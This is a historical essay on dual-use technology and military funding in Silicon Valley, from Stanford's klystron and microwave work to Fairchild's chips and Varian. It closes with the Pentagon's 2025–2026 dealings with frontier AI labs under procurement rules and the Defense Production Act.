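# Dual-use technology, Silicon Valley and the US government: the history and what it means for frontier AI labs

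## Dual-use technology and how the US government pays for it

Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses, whichever came first. Examples include radar tubes, microchips, jet engines, satellite navigation, encryption and the large AI models behind chatbots. Silicon Valley, the area around Stanford University south of San Francisco, has made and sold dual-use technology since before the United States entered the Second World War. For most of that time the US military has bought its products, funded its research or both, though its involvement has sometimes been unwelcome. The companies that build today's most capable AI models deal with the same government, partly under laws that Congress wrote for steel mills and tank factories.

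### Spin-off and spin-on

In spin-off, a technology developed for the military moves into civilian products. The klystron, a vacuum tube that generates and amplifies microwaves, is a good example, although it began with civilian flying. Caryotakis (1998), in *The Klystron*, traces it to Stanford in the late 1930s, where Russell Varian, a physicist, and his brother Sigurd, a former airline pilot, wanted a transmitter that would let aircraft land without visibility. In the tube, an oscillating voltage slows some electrons in a steady beam and speeds up others, so that the fast ones catch up with the slow ones and form bunches. The bunches then pass through a metal cavity and give up their energy to it as microwaves.

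In 1939 Stanford sold the Sperry Gyroscope Company the rights to the klystron tube. During the war Sperry and British laboratories perfected a version that supplied the reference signal in radar receivers, and American factories made it in large numbers. After the war a Stanford group designed a klystron more than a thousand times as powerful as any before it, to drive a particle accelerator, and the Varians founded their own company in 1948. Klystrons were used in television transmitters, space communications and the huge Cold War radars that scanned for Soviet missiles from Alaska, Canada and Greenland. SLAC (2014), the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, lists medical and industrial equipment among the tube's current uses.

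Spin-on is the military adoption of civilian technology. For example, in December 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform where its staff can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, and by then more than 1.7 million of its 3 million or so personnel had used the platform. Most of the uses the Pentagon describes are office work, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members compare the platform to an ordinary commercial product and doubt that it multiplies fighting power.

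Technology does not move between military and civilian use by itself. *Dual Use Technology* (Bailey, 1993), a study by an Air Force colonel, calls the classic idea of free and effortless spin-off flawed, because little technology moves unless people work at moving it. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), written for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adds that civilian industry has usually tuned its equipment to its own market and has no reason to switch unless the military version is much better or cheaper. It also describes two kinds of spin-on, in which the military either buys a finished product more or less off the shelf or invests early in commercial development to steer the result towards its needs. GenAI.mil is plainly a case of buying off the shelf.

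### Why the label describes a use

Every current definition of dual-use depends on what something could be used for. In 1992 Congress defined dual-use as products, services and processes capable of meeting both military and non-military requirements. White and colleagues also require that they be viable in a competitive market. A product can have uses in both sectors but sell only to the military because it is too expensive for civilians.

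Two identical prototype guns can fall under different US export rules because of a line in a contract. The US Munitions List, which sets out the military items under the State Department's export rules, includes howitzers and mortars by name. It also covers experimental guns above .50 calibre that the Pentagon funds. But according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, that last control doesn't apply if the Pentagon's contract identifies the gun as meant for both civil and military use.

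"Dual-use" also has a looser sense. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) uses it for any technology with a good intended purpose and a harmful unintended one, whether or not the military is involved. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came close to this sense with the term "dual-use foundation models", a category that *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats as roughly equivalent to "frontier models". The older sense, technology with both military and civilian uses, is the relevant one for the history of Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

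A missile part is fairly easy to classify because it has a size, a range and a purpose, and adapting it for another purpose is expensive. Some military features conflict with civilian needs. White and colleagues give the example of stealth, which no airline would want because air traffic controllers need to see the plane. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, makes a similar point about the Aegis missile defence system. Aegis can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly at most other things, so a rival state can infer something from where the US puts it.

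A general-purpose AI model gives an inspector far less evidence of whether its use is civilian or military. Hickey attributes this to how cheap it is to convert a model from one use to the other. A developer first trains the model on a vast range of general data, which is the expensive step. Adapting it to a particular field afterwards, known as fine-tuning, takes much less data and money. A model for medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could be adapted to sort intelligence reports. The trained model is also a relatively small set of files that is easy to copy without anyone noticing. Hickey concludes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it.

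That overstates the difficulty in some settings. Under Hickey's own scheme, military hardware is easy to recognise, so a model wired into a drone is easy to classify. A model on a server is harder. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is recognisable as military mainly by the secure environment around it, since many of its features come from the commercial service. Misclassifying AI may also do more harm than misclassifying earlier technologies. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that railways spread everywhere but had no destructive power of their own, while nuclear technology was highly destructive but stayed fairly secure in government hands. AI could spread as widely as railways and have the destructive potential of nuclear technology.

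### Four ways to act on a technology

A government that wants something from a technology can pay for the research, buy the product, regulate its sale and export, or order a company to supply it.

Government research funding reaches a firm before the firm has anything to sell. It covers risks that no company would take alone, and the firm gains know-how and trained people. In exchange, the government chooses the problem and takes some of the rights to the result. According to Bailey, it took nearly all of those rights until 1980. It owned the inventions it funded and licensed them to anyone who asked. Some inventions went unused because no company would pay to develop a product that its rivals could immediately copy. A 1980 law gave universities some control over such patents, and a 1987 executive order let institutions doing federally funded research claim title to their inventions. Sometimes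 the government and industry share the cost of research. Sematech, a consortium set up to improve American chip manufacturing, had a budget of $200 million, half from the federal government and half from its fourteen member companies.

Procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, brings a firm revenue and sometimes a customer willing to pay for a product that is still too expensive for everyone else. In return, the firm accepts the government's rules. In the early 1990s those included special accounting standards and military specifications that could force a company to keep separate production lines. Bailey writes that the Pentagon long ranked equipment built to military specifications first and commercial goods last, until Congress reversed the order in 1992. More recently, in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt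 an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Such a clause lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own usage policy forbids it.

Export rules bring a firm no money, and they can make it lose foreign customers. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the Commerce Department bureau in charge, says that the main civilian set, the Export Administration Regulations, covers purely civilian items as well as dual-use goods. Having no military customers therefore does not exempt a company. The rules may also protect a company from competition. US controls keep advanced chips from China, and any Chinese developer that goes without them is a weaker rival to the American AI companies. Hickey calls control over computing power a coarse tool because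 it often reduces civilian and military capacity together.

The government's power to compel supply comes from the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act originally granted seven powers, including requisitioning property and fixing wages and prices. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Under the remaining powers, the president can make a company accept a contract, require it to fill government orders first, and direct where scarce goods go. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists uses ranging from pandemic supplies to the 2022 baby formula shortage. The company gets a paying customer, and under other parts of the act it may get loans or purchase incentives to expand production. But it can no longer choose whom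 to serve first, or whether to serve the government at all, and refusing an order can be a crime.

How far the Defense Production Act reaches into software is unsettled. Rozenshtein writes that the government routinely uses its power to have its orders filled first, which already covers software and IT services, but has barely used the broader power to allocate goods since the Korean War. The regulations normally let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. This is harder to apply to an AI model sold under a usage policy than to steel, because a court would have to decide whether the same model without the policy is the same product or a new one. The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the act against the AI company Anthropic raised this question, and Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat may change a company's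 behaviour without any ruling.

The act is also not permanent, despite its age. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it only to 30 September 2026, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to advance a bill to rewrite the act, according to CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

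### The main actors

Most accounts begin with Stanford. Under Frederick Terman, its dean of engineering, the university became a leading centre of electronics after the Second World War, and military contracts paid for much of the research. This followed the pattern set by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which from 1941 paid firms and universities to do war research in their own laboratories. ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, was founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. It paid for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

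Venture capital funds can also support a young company that has no product yet. They pool money from investors, buy shares in new firms and hope to sell those shares at a large profit when a firm goes public or is acquired. A government sponsor would want a say in the research rather than a share of the company.

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The Pentagon gets xAI's model under the name Starshield AI. In 2025, the Pentagon offered these four companies awards worth up to $800 million in total. All four already had civilian products on the market.

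### Chronology

- 1940: The National Defense Research Committee starts placing war research with universities and firms.
- 1941: OSRD takes over the committee and its contracts.
- 1948: The Varian brothers found Varian Associates.
- 1950: Truman signs the Defense Production Act.
- 1958: The Pentagon founds ARPA.
- 1969: The ARPANET carries its first messages.
- 1980: Congress gives universities rights in inventions made with federal money.
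- 1992: Congress tells the Pentagon to consider commercial technology first.
- 2018: Google decides not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after protests by its staff.
- 2025: The Pentagon makes its awards to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and opens GenAI.mil in December.
- February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on military use.
- August 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil.
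- September 2026: A federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a ruling that still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

Some historians and critics argue that military money built Silicon Valley, others that the valley grew by leaving the military market, and others that military ties distort technology and weaken public control over it. They disagree about how much growth defence research caused, and about whether the companies have needed the government more than it has needed them. They also disagree about whether paying for a technology gives the state lasting control over it, and whether a supplier or the public can limit what the military does with it.

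## The view that military money built Silicon Valley

Silicon Valley executives have often denied that the government had much to do with the region's success. In 2000 a venture capitalist who had worked there since 1963 told the *New York Times* that he didn't think government had ever had a role. In *Cold War Armory*, the business historian Thomas Heinrich (2002) compares that remark with one from the chipmaker AMD, which worried in 1991 about looking like a major player in the military-industrial complex. AMD was then the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits.

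Heinrich is one of several historians who treat military money as central to the region's growth. Stuart Leslie traces the money through Stanford's laboratories, Rebecca Lowen through the university's administration, and Heinrich through local firms' orders. Margaret O'Mara's *The Code* covers the whole period from the Cold War to the late 2010s. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The Code by Margaret O'Mara* describes her main story as the federal government "mattering most of all" in shaping the valley. In its strongest form, the argument is that the military funded research that private companies would not, then bought the resulting devices while they were still too expensive or too specialised for anyone else.

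### Terman's war and Stanford's contracts

Before the war, Stanford's electrical engineering department had about five faculty members. Frederick Terman, its radio specialist, supported students and bought equipment partly with income from textbook royalties and small patents. In 1942 he moved to Harvard to direct the Radio Research Laboratory, which OSRD funded to find ways of defeating enemy radar. Its main products, according to Villard's *Frederick Emmons Terman*, were transmitters that jammed radar, receivers that located it, and strips of foil that produced an echo like a bomber's.

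The laboratory grew to about 800 people. Besides designing devices, it had a special office that followed each one from the prototype through the factory to the training of its users, and the office's work ended only when the device was having an effect in the field. Terman came to think that delivering a device on time mattered more than refining it. He also came home with a reputation among the people in Washington who would soon fund research.

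Terman returned to Stanford as dean of engineering and wanted to use that reputation. Stanford's president, Donald Tresidder, encouraged faculty to seek defence contracts but didn't want the university to depend on them. In 1947 he warned other university presidents that "the hand which holds the purse strings sways the throne". Lowen describes the dispute between the two men in Stanford Magazine's *Exploiting a Wonderful Opportunity* (2012). Terman planned to pay part of the faculty's salaries from federal contracts and spend the money this freed on equipment and staff, which would attract more contracts. As Villard explains, if a sponsor covered half of a professor's time, a department could appoint two professors for the price of one.

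In 1946 Stanford, under Tresidder, set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to do research for private companies, and the next year Tresidder fired its director for pursuing government work instead. But commercial clients did not cover the costs. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that the university had to advance SRI about $600,000 before a new director pursued military contracts and turned its losses into a surplus. By 1965 the government supplied 82 per cent of SRI's revenue, including about 64 per cent from the military. This is good evidence for the view, because SRI tried private funding first and it fell short.

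Tresidder died in early 1948, and Terman's plan prevailed. When the Korean War began in 1950, SRI and Stanford's engineering programme each had more than $2 million in government contracts. By 1969 Stanford itself held $16.4 million in military contracts, the fourth-largest total of any American university.

The Pentagon's wishes were only part of the cause. Lowen's *Creating the Cold War University* gives a crucial role to university administrators, who had been under financial pressure since the Depression and made their institutions dependent on outside patrons. Stanford sought military funding as much as the military sought its research.

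### From the laboratory to the industrial park

After the war Terman got Navy money for research on the travelling wave tube, a vacuum tube that amplifies microwave signals over a very wide range of frequencies. The tube suited the American aircraft that flew along and over Soviet borders to record the radars a bomber would have to evade. Soviet crews kept their radars switched off or transmitted only briefly, so a receiver that swept mechanically through the frequencies would often miss the signal. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who started out at one of the valley's military electronics firms and tells the story with enthusiasm, writes in *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part X* that the new tube could tune about a thousand times faster than any other device.

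In early 1950 the Office of Naval Research asked Terman to go beyond tubes and build prototypes of whole systems. The Navy told him that time was the constraint, not money. The new applied laboratory doubled the size of Stanford's electronics programme. Researchers used discoveries about tubes to find new ways to jam or intercept radar, and they advanced the tube research to meet the needs of those systems. Military laboratories evaluated Stanford's prototypes and then paid companies to manufacture them in volume.

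Companies therefore had good reason to be near Stanford. More than a hundred government contractors reviewed the university's work at a classified meeting in 1955, and Blank writes that the military listened to Terman's advice on which contractors should get production orders. Some Stanford researchers also left to start firms. R. A. Huggins, a research associate, founded Huggins Laboratories in 1948 and put the first commercially made travelling wave tube on the market. Military research contracts helped the firm expand. By the early 1960s the valley had about a third of the national business in these tubes. Blank writes in *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part V* that microwave jobs grew from 700 to 7,000 over about ten years.

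Stanford formed the Stanford Industrial Park in 1951, giving these companies a place to settle. *Frederick E. Terman and the rise of Silicon Valley* (2003) credits Terman, backed by Varian Associates, with turning an ordinary plan for housing and industry into the backbone of the region. Varian moved in first, and Hewlett-Packard, General Electric and Lockheed followed. A company in the park could hire Stanford's graduates, consult its professors, and sell its products to the military sponsors of the university's research.

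### Watkins-Johnson

Dean Watkins led Stanford's research on travelling wave tubes. In 1957 he proposed to Richard Johnson, who ran the microwave tube department at Hughes Aircraft, that they start a company to make use of the work. *H. Richard Johnson* (O'Laughlin, 2016) reports that Watkins raised $1 million from a California land company, Kern County Land. Most of the other tube firms from Stanford had started on military contracts. But Kern's investor, Tommy Davis, knew Terman through military contacts, and Terman joined the new company's board.

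Watkins-Johnson's first income came from Hewlett-Packard, which two of Terman's former students had founded. Hewlett-Packard paid $80,000 for six tunable microwave oscillators. Watkins-Johnson soon won a Navy contract for a 100,000-watt tube. It made a profit in its first year on sales of about $500,000, and ten years later its annual sales had passed $31 million. It went from making tubes to making complete receivers, which American intelligence agencies used on ships, planes and secret listening posts around the Soviet Union.

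Watkins-Johnson grew by moving into products close to what it already made. In 1977 it moved from receiving radar signals to jamming them. The Navy wanted simulators that imitated Soviet jamming so that its radar crews could practise against it. Watkins-Johnson spent two years on parts of such systems, then reused much of the design in a $4 million simulator. It used an ordinary commercial computer to control the simulator, so its engineers could work on an unusual antenna. In the 1980s it won the contract for the radar seeker in a new air-to-air missile, partly because its team had made the seeker small enough to fit.

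Watkins-Johnson's dependence on the Pentagon hurt it in 1969, when sales fell 18 per cent, largely because of delays in Pentagon funding, according to Jeffrey Covell in *Watkins-Johnson Company*. In 1988 defence products still brought in 90 per cent of the company's $280 million revenue. As military budgets shrank, it turned to machines that deposit thin films on silicon wafers. By 1995 wafer equipment brought in 60 per cent of sales and the company was the third-largest maker of such machines in the world, according to Covell, so Heinrich is too harsh in treating the move as a failed venture by a firm with no marketing skills. Competition then became too fierce, a move into wireless communications failed, and the owners sold the company off in pieces.

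The case fits the historians' argument well. The military funded much of the research behind the company and bought most of its output for thirty years. But private investors put up the money to start it, betting that it would find customers.

### Lockheed and the size of the military market

Lockheed was far larger than any of the microwave firms. In 1956 it moved its missile division from Burbank, near Los Angeles, to Sunnyvale, mainly to draw on Stanford's electrical engineers. It hired professors as consultants and paid half the salary of the head of Stanford's aeronautical engineering department. The division grew from 200 employees in 1956 to 25,000 in 1964, when it was building the Polaris missile for the Navy's submarines. Polaris brought in $3.5 billion up to 1967, and a contract for its successor, Trident, was worth another $6.6 billion in 1973. Lockheed also built many of the country's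 spy satellites in Sunnyvale.

Some of this work helped civilian industry in ways nobody had planned. Satellites failed when tiny particles came loose in zero gravity and got into delicate equipment, so Lockheed built one of the world's largest clean rooms, a sealed building with filtered air. The construction firm Rudolph and Sletten learned to build high-technology plants through its work at Lockheed and later worked for computer companies. Dust can also ruin chips, and chipmakers became the largest users of clean rooms in the 1970s and 1980s.

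Heinrich writes that at the height of the Reagan administration's military build-up in the 1980s, Santa Clara County received almost $5 billion a year in military contracts, more than all but two other American counties. In 1990 Lockheed's local division had $5.1 billion in defence sales and 20,000 employees in the valley. Heinrich's table of the largest contractors that year lists eight firms with combined defence sales of about $8.7 billion, but his text gives more than $11 billion in contracts for the nine largest. A missing ninth firm is unlikely to explain the difference, since it would need more defence sales than every firm in the table except Lockheed.

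Heinrich estimates that missile, satellite and military electronics firms employed as much as a quarter of the region's workforce and brought in roughly 30 per cent of its manufacturing revenue in the 1980s. That rules out the venture capitalist's claim that government had no role. It also means that at least three quarters of the valley's workers worked elsewhere, though some of their employers sold parts to the defence firms or had started with military customers.

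The early chip industry is the main example. In the early 1960s almost all American integrated circuits went into either the Minuteman II missile or NASA's Apollo programme. An interview in Nextgov's *How Silicon Valley Maintains its Competitive Edge* (2019) explains that such orders bring more than revenue, because when the government buys a new product, manufacturers can expand production and the price falls for private customers.

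Heinrich finds the same combination of research money and demand twenty years later. From 1977 DARPA funded work on chip design and computer architecture at Stanford and Berkeley. Andreas Bechtolsheim, a doctoral student at Stanford, used a DARPA grant to develop a workstation, a powerful desktop computer. He co-founded Sun Microsystems in 1982. The next year DARPA gave universities money to buy Sun's machines, when as much as 80 per cent of the company's output went to academic institutions.

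### Small batches and the limits of the argument

Heinrich also argues that defence work shaped how the valley's companies were organised. In the 1990s admirers of the region praised its networks of specialised firms, which made small runs of advanced products, bought parts from one another and moved quickly into new niches. Heinrich says this way of working began in military contracting, which the best-known account of these networks, AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage*, does not analyse in detail.

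American planners expected Soviet forces to outnumber their own, so they wanted better weapons rather than more of them. That meant short production runs of very complicated machines. No company had all the skills to build a missile, so prime contractors, which dealt directly with the government and were responsible for a whole system, hired hundreds of specialist firms. Soviet countermeasures kept changing what the military needed, so these firms moved into related products. Watkins-Johnson, for example, started making jamming equipment.

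By the 1970s, military orders made up only about a tenth of the chip industry's sales, and the big firms mass-produced standard memory chips in runs of at least 100,000. When Japanese competitors took over that market in the 1980s, Silicon Valley firms went back to making custom chips, and the military again became an important customer. By the end of the Cold War, LSI Logic, a leading custom chip maker, earned more than a fifth of its revenue from military work.

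This is convincing evidence that defence firms worked in small batches first, but weaker evidence that commercial chipmakers learned the method from them. Heinrich gives two other reasons for chipmakers' move to small batches in the 1980s: Japanese firms had made standard memory chips unprofitable, and design software had made short runs affordable. Being good at military work also did not usually help a company sell to civilians. Lockheed's satellites were too expensive for commercial buyers, and when the company tried to sell images based on its spy satellite technology, the government refused it a licence.

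Heinrich cautions against reading his argument as a claim that the region's economy was a by-product of the Cold War. He also credits its entrepreneurial culture, its venture capital and the close ties between universities and industry. Military money cannot be the whole explanation, because the two counties that received more of it than Santa Clara did not become Silicon Valley. Military money and a good university together don't fully explain the region's success either. Planners in Texas, New Jersey and South Korea hired Terman to help them repeat his success, with mixed results. Heppler (2017), in notes on a study by Leslie and Robert Kargon, lists overestimating the importance of an educational institution among Terman's mistakes.

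The evidence for this view is strongest in microwave electronics, missiles and satellites, which would hardly have existed in the valley without military customers. For chips and computers, it shows that the military supplied important early demand and some of the research. Company histories cannot establish how much of the later growth would have happened anyway.

### What AI companies might owe

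People who want different things from technology companies appeal to this history. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, which sells software to the military, argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that the valley's founders worked with the government on problems of national importance, and that later generations turned to consumer apps and advertising. They say that engineers who have prospered under American protection have an obligation to help defend the country now that software and AI are becoming central to military power. According to Responsible Statecraft, Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told an audience at Davos in 2023 that the company wanted employees who were "on the side of the West" and that anyone who disagreed should work somewhere else.

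The economist Mariana Mazzucato draws a different lesson in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), which is about innovation in general. She argues that the state not only corrects market failures but also creates new markets, by making long, uncertain investments before private investors will. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and voice recognition, all of which benefited from public funding. Taxpayers carried much of the early risk, including the cost of failed projects, while shareholders kept most of the profit. She proposes that the public should get a return on its investment, for example through royalties, shares in companies, or loans that firms repay if they succeed.

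Applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, these arguments lead to two separate demands, that the lab work for the military and that it pay the public a royalty. A lab could do either without the other, and the history of Watkins-Johnson and Lockheed gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Each argument also depends on the premise that a past benefit creates an obligation today. Much of the money in Heinrich's account paid for goods, such as the missiles the Navy bought from Lockheed. A customer has no obvious claim on what its supplier does next, and even less on what another company does sixty years later. Research funding is a better basis for a claim, because the results spread to people who never paid for them. But the government set terms for research too. Heinrich notes that in the 1960s NASA began to claim the patent rights to inventions its contractors made with its money and to license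 them to other contractors, and that other agencies later did the same. Mazzucato can reasonably reply that the public got a bad deal, but that is mainly a reason to ask for better terms in future.

It is also hard to say who owes the debt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded in the last eleven years or so, with private money. They rely on chips and networks that defence research helped develop, but so do banks, hospitals and AI developers in China. If everyone who benefits from that research owes something for it, the usual way to collect is through taxes. Mazzucato's answer is that big technology companies are very good at avoiding taxes. That may well be right, but it is an argument about tax and would apply to a company with no military history.

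Karp and Zamiska's argument has another gap. A company might owe its country something without owing it military work, or without owing it military work on whatever terms the Pentagon prefers. Tresidder thought Stanford should help strengthen the nation's defences, but he also worried about what dependence on the government would do to the university. Someone who runs an AI lab today could hold both views.

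Circumstances have also changed. Military orders mattered so much to Watkins-Johnson because few other customers wanted what it made. The AI labs already had civilian products when the Pentagon made its awards in 2025, so their technology did not depend on military demand. Mazzucato's case is stronger where the government still funds what private investors will not. In those cases, it can write a royalty or a share of the company into the contract before it pays.

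## The view that Silicon Valley grew by leaving the military market

Few historians dispute that the chip industry's first customers were military. Some historians and several free-market economists attribute the valley's later growth to firms that used military orders to get started, then cut their prices and went after civilian customers. In their view, these firms were the most successful, while those that stayed with the Pentagon rose and fell with its budget. Some also argue that the habits behind this success, such as leaving one firm to start another, were older than the Cold War.

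### Radio before the Cold War

*How Silicon Valley Came to Be* (Sturgeon, 2000) begins the valley's history in 1909 with the Federal Telegraph Company of Palo Alto, whereas most histories begin with Terman's Stanford or the transistor. According to Sturgeon, a recent Stanford graduate named Cyril Elwell acquired the American rights to a Danish radio transmitter and asked Stanford's president for money. San Francisco financiers then invested too. This was about thirty years before Terman helped Hewlett and Packard start their company.

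Federal's engineers soon left to start their own firms. Three of them set up in a garage in Napa in 1910, and their loudspeakers became the basis of Magnavox. Charles Litton, who ran Federal's vacuum tube department, stayed in California when the parent company moved manufacturing to New Jersey, and in 1932 he began making machinery for tube factories.

Sturgeon thinks these firms cooperated largely because they had a common opponent. After the First World War, the government arranged a deal that gave the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) control of the main radio patents, and RCA and its partners refused to sell tubes to competitors. Engineers around San Francisco helped one another design their own. When Ralph Heintz's company needed tubes for its ship radios, Litton helped it choose the glass. The local firms mostly avoided making home radios, where RCA was strongest, and made components,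 instruments and military equipment instead.

Federal's history is good evidence that Terman, who had spent a summer there as an intern, did not invent the valley's way of doing business, but poor evidence that the industry grew up without the military. By Sturgeon's own account, the Navy tried Federal's transmitter in 1912 and immediately ordered ten, and orders during the First World War took the company from 30 employees to 300. After the war the orders stopped and Federal went back to commercial telegraphy. According to Adams's *America's Overseas Empire and the Beginnings of Silicon Valley*, the company earned significant revenue only after the Navy became a major customer. *Arc of Empire* (2017) adds that it relied on support from the State Department.

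### Open networks and engineers' know-how

AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of electronics firms around Boston. Both regions had a leading engineering university and plenty of military money after the war. Saxenian argues that they later diverged because their companies worked differently. Boston's big firms did most things in-house and guarded what they knew. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often, talked to people at rival firms and bought parts from specialist suppliers, so the region could adapt even when a company failed. If Saxenian is right, military money can't explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, because both regions had it, though both may still have needed it.

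Christophe Lécuyer's *Making Silicon Valley* (2006) puts more weight on what local engineers knew how to make. In *From tubes to chips*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist Kenneth Flamm finds it persuasive that the valley's chipmakers built on materials and equipment developed for vacuum tubes, and that the tube firms grew out of the radio makers and amateur radio enthusiasts of the 1920s. However, military contracts made those tube firms large during the Second World War, and afterwards only the ones that kept interesting the military in new tubes prospered. The military therefore paid for much of the work in which the engineers practised their skills.

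Lécuyer disagrees with other historians mainly about the 1960s. In *Silicon for industry*, Lécuyer (1999) complains that they have written a great deal about military support for silicon technology and very little about how the industry moved to commercial customers. He credits Fairchild Semiconductor with starting that move.

### Fairchild and the military

Fairchild Semiconductor began in 1957, when eight researchers left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor. They raised $1.38 million from an East Coast company, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. Shockley had concentrated on an unusual type of diode that had no ready market, but the eight decided to make silicon transistors, which did. One of them, Robert Noyce, who later ran the company, said in an interview with Wolff (1975), *Oral-History: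 Robert N. Noyce*, that the market for silicon transistors was mainly military.

The Air Force needed fast transistors that could withstand high temperatures. In July 1958 Fairchild delivered its first order, a hundred silicon transistors at $150 each. FedTech (2018) puts that price at thirty times the going rate for transistors made of germanium, the usual material. Fairchild then beat Texas Instruments to supply transistors for the guidance system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Charlie Sporck, who later ran Fairchild's manufacturing, called the Minuteman programme "a godsend", because the military would pay for performance and a small company needed some way to compete with much larger ones.

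Noyce was much less keen on letting the military pay for research. In interviews for *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (2001), Sporck and Gordon Moore, another of the eight founders, both confirmed that the company disliked direct government contracts. Noyce told Wolff that military money never covered more than 4 per cent of research and development spending. Moore wrote in an internal report in January 1963 that government contracts had taken up about 5 per cent of the laboratory's effort the year before and had provided "invaluable experience". A colleague recalled that Fairchild picked government projects that would also help its commercial products.

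A company can turn down military research money and still sell to the military. Fairchild took very little of the research money, but it sold to military customers from its first order on.

Noyce had a practical reason to keep control of his research. In the late 1950s the Air Force was funding "molecular engineering", an attempt to build an electronic function into a material almost atom by atom. Noyce thought this was the wrong approach, because electronics had always advanced by combining simple parts. His integrated circuit, or chip, put transistors and resistors on one piece of silicon and connected them with a metal film on top. He said that no government money went into it, and that Fairchild pursued it with more dedication than it might have given to contract work. But he said the military's wish for smaller components was one of the main motives, and that Westinghouse was on the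 right track with a similar technique while receiving Air Force support.

### How chips became cheap enough for civilians

Noyce called the military market a "stepping-stone". Military customers would pay almost anything to reduce size and weight, so Fairchild could charge them high prices and use the money to develop chips for commercial computers. NASA, a civilian government agency, used Fairchild's first chips in the Apollo guidance computer.

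When the Air Force decided to use chips in the Minuteman II missile, Fairchild did not bid. Noyce told Wolff this was because the Air Force wanted circuits with unproven features, on a schedule he thought Fairchild couldn't meet. Texas Instruments took the contract. By Noyce's account, the contract tied up Texas Instruments' capacity for a couple of years, and Fairchild gained commercial customers at its rival's expense.

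The main obstacle was price. One bad transistor can ruin a whole circuit, so the proportion of working circuits falls quickly as designs grow. If nine in ten transistors on a wafer work, a circuit with twenty transistors has only about a 12 per cent chance of working (0.9 to the power of 20). For its more complicated early designs, Fairchild averaged perhaps one working circuit for every two wafers it started. Civilian customers could instead buy separate transistors and wire them together. Fairchild eventually cut prices so drastically that a chip cost less than buying the parts and connecting them.

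Fairchild also cut prices to attack a competitor. Flamm writes that Fairchild was slow to exploit its invention, and that several of its engineers left to found chip companies, including Signetics. In 1964 Fairchild began selling its own versions of Signetics' designs at half the price, to hurt Signetics and discourage others from leaving. It was selling below cost and betting that larger volumes would bring the cost down. Noyce remembered reaching a one-dollar chip by about 1963. That is probably a little early, since Flamm dates Fairchild's volume production to 1964. By 1965 the company was shipping one family of chips in quantities of half a million or more.

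Civilian customers needed more than a low price. Lécuyer describes how Fairchild hired engineers from the computer and consumer electronics industries, who designed the components and the products that might use them. The company borrowed mass-production methods from carmakers and electrical manufacturers and opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in 1963.

The timing broadly fits the argument. Between 1960 and 1975, while the government's share of chip purchases was falling, employment in Santa Clara County grew by 156 per cent, compared with 46 per cent nationally. But Lockheed's hiring accounts for some of the early growth. The Pentagon also gave Fairchild a reason to look beyond the military market. In the early 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cut budgets, demanded more competition and reduced the number of contracts that went to a single supplier. According to Flamm, Lécuyer sees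 these reforms as a major reason why the valley's companies looked for other customers.

### Varian Associates

McNamara's changes hit Varian Associates, the klystron company, much harder. Its first major contract, in 1948, was for klystrons in atomic bomb fuses, and a $1.5 million Pentagon loan financed its laboratory in the Stanford Industrial Park. It had a profitable sideline in scientific instruments, but its main business was tubes for radar, jamming, military communications and space systems.

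In 1963 the Pentagon temporarily bought fewer microwave tubes because McNamara wanted to reduce its stock of electronic parts. Varian, which made 65 per cent of its sales to the military, reported a loss of $1 million in 1964. Its president, Edward Ginzton, responded with a series of mergers and acquisitions, and Varian's product lines came to include medical instruments and equipment for chip factories as well as tubes. The military share of sales fell to 46 per cent by 1966 and was forecast to reach 25 per cent by 1971. But in 1971 Varian had another sharp loss. Ginzton's successors went back to military customers, with products such as amplifiers for warships and night-vision equipment for pilots, and gradually raised their share of sales to about 60 per cent.

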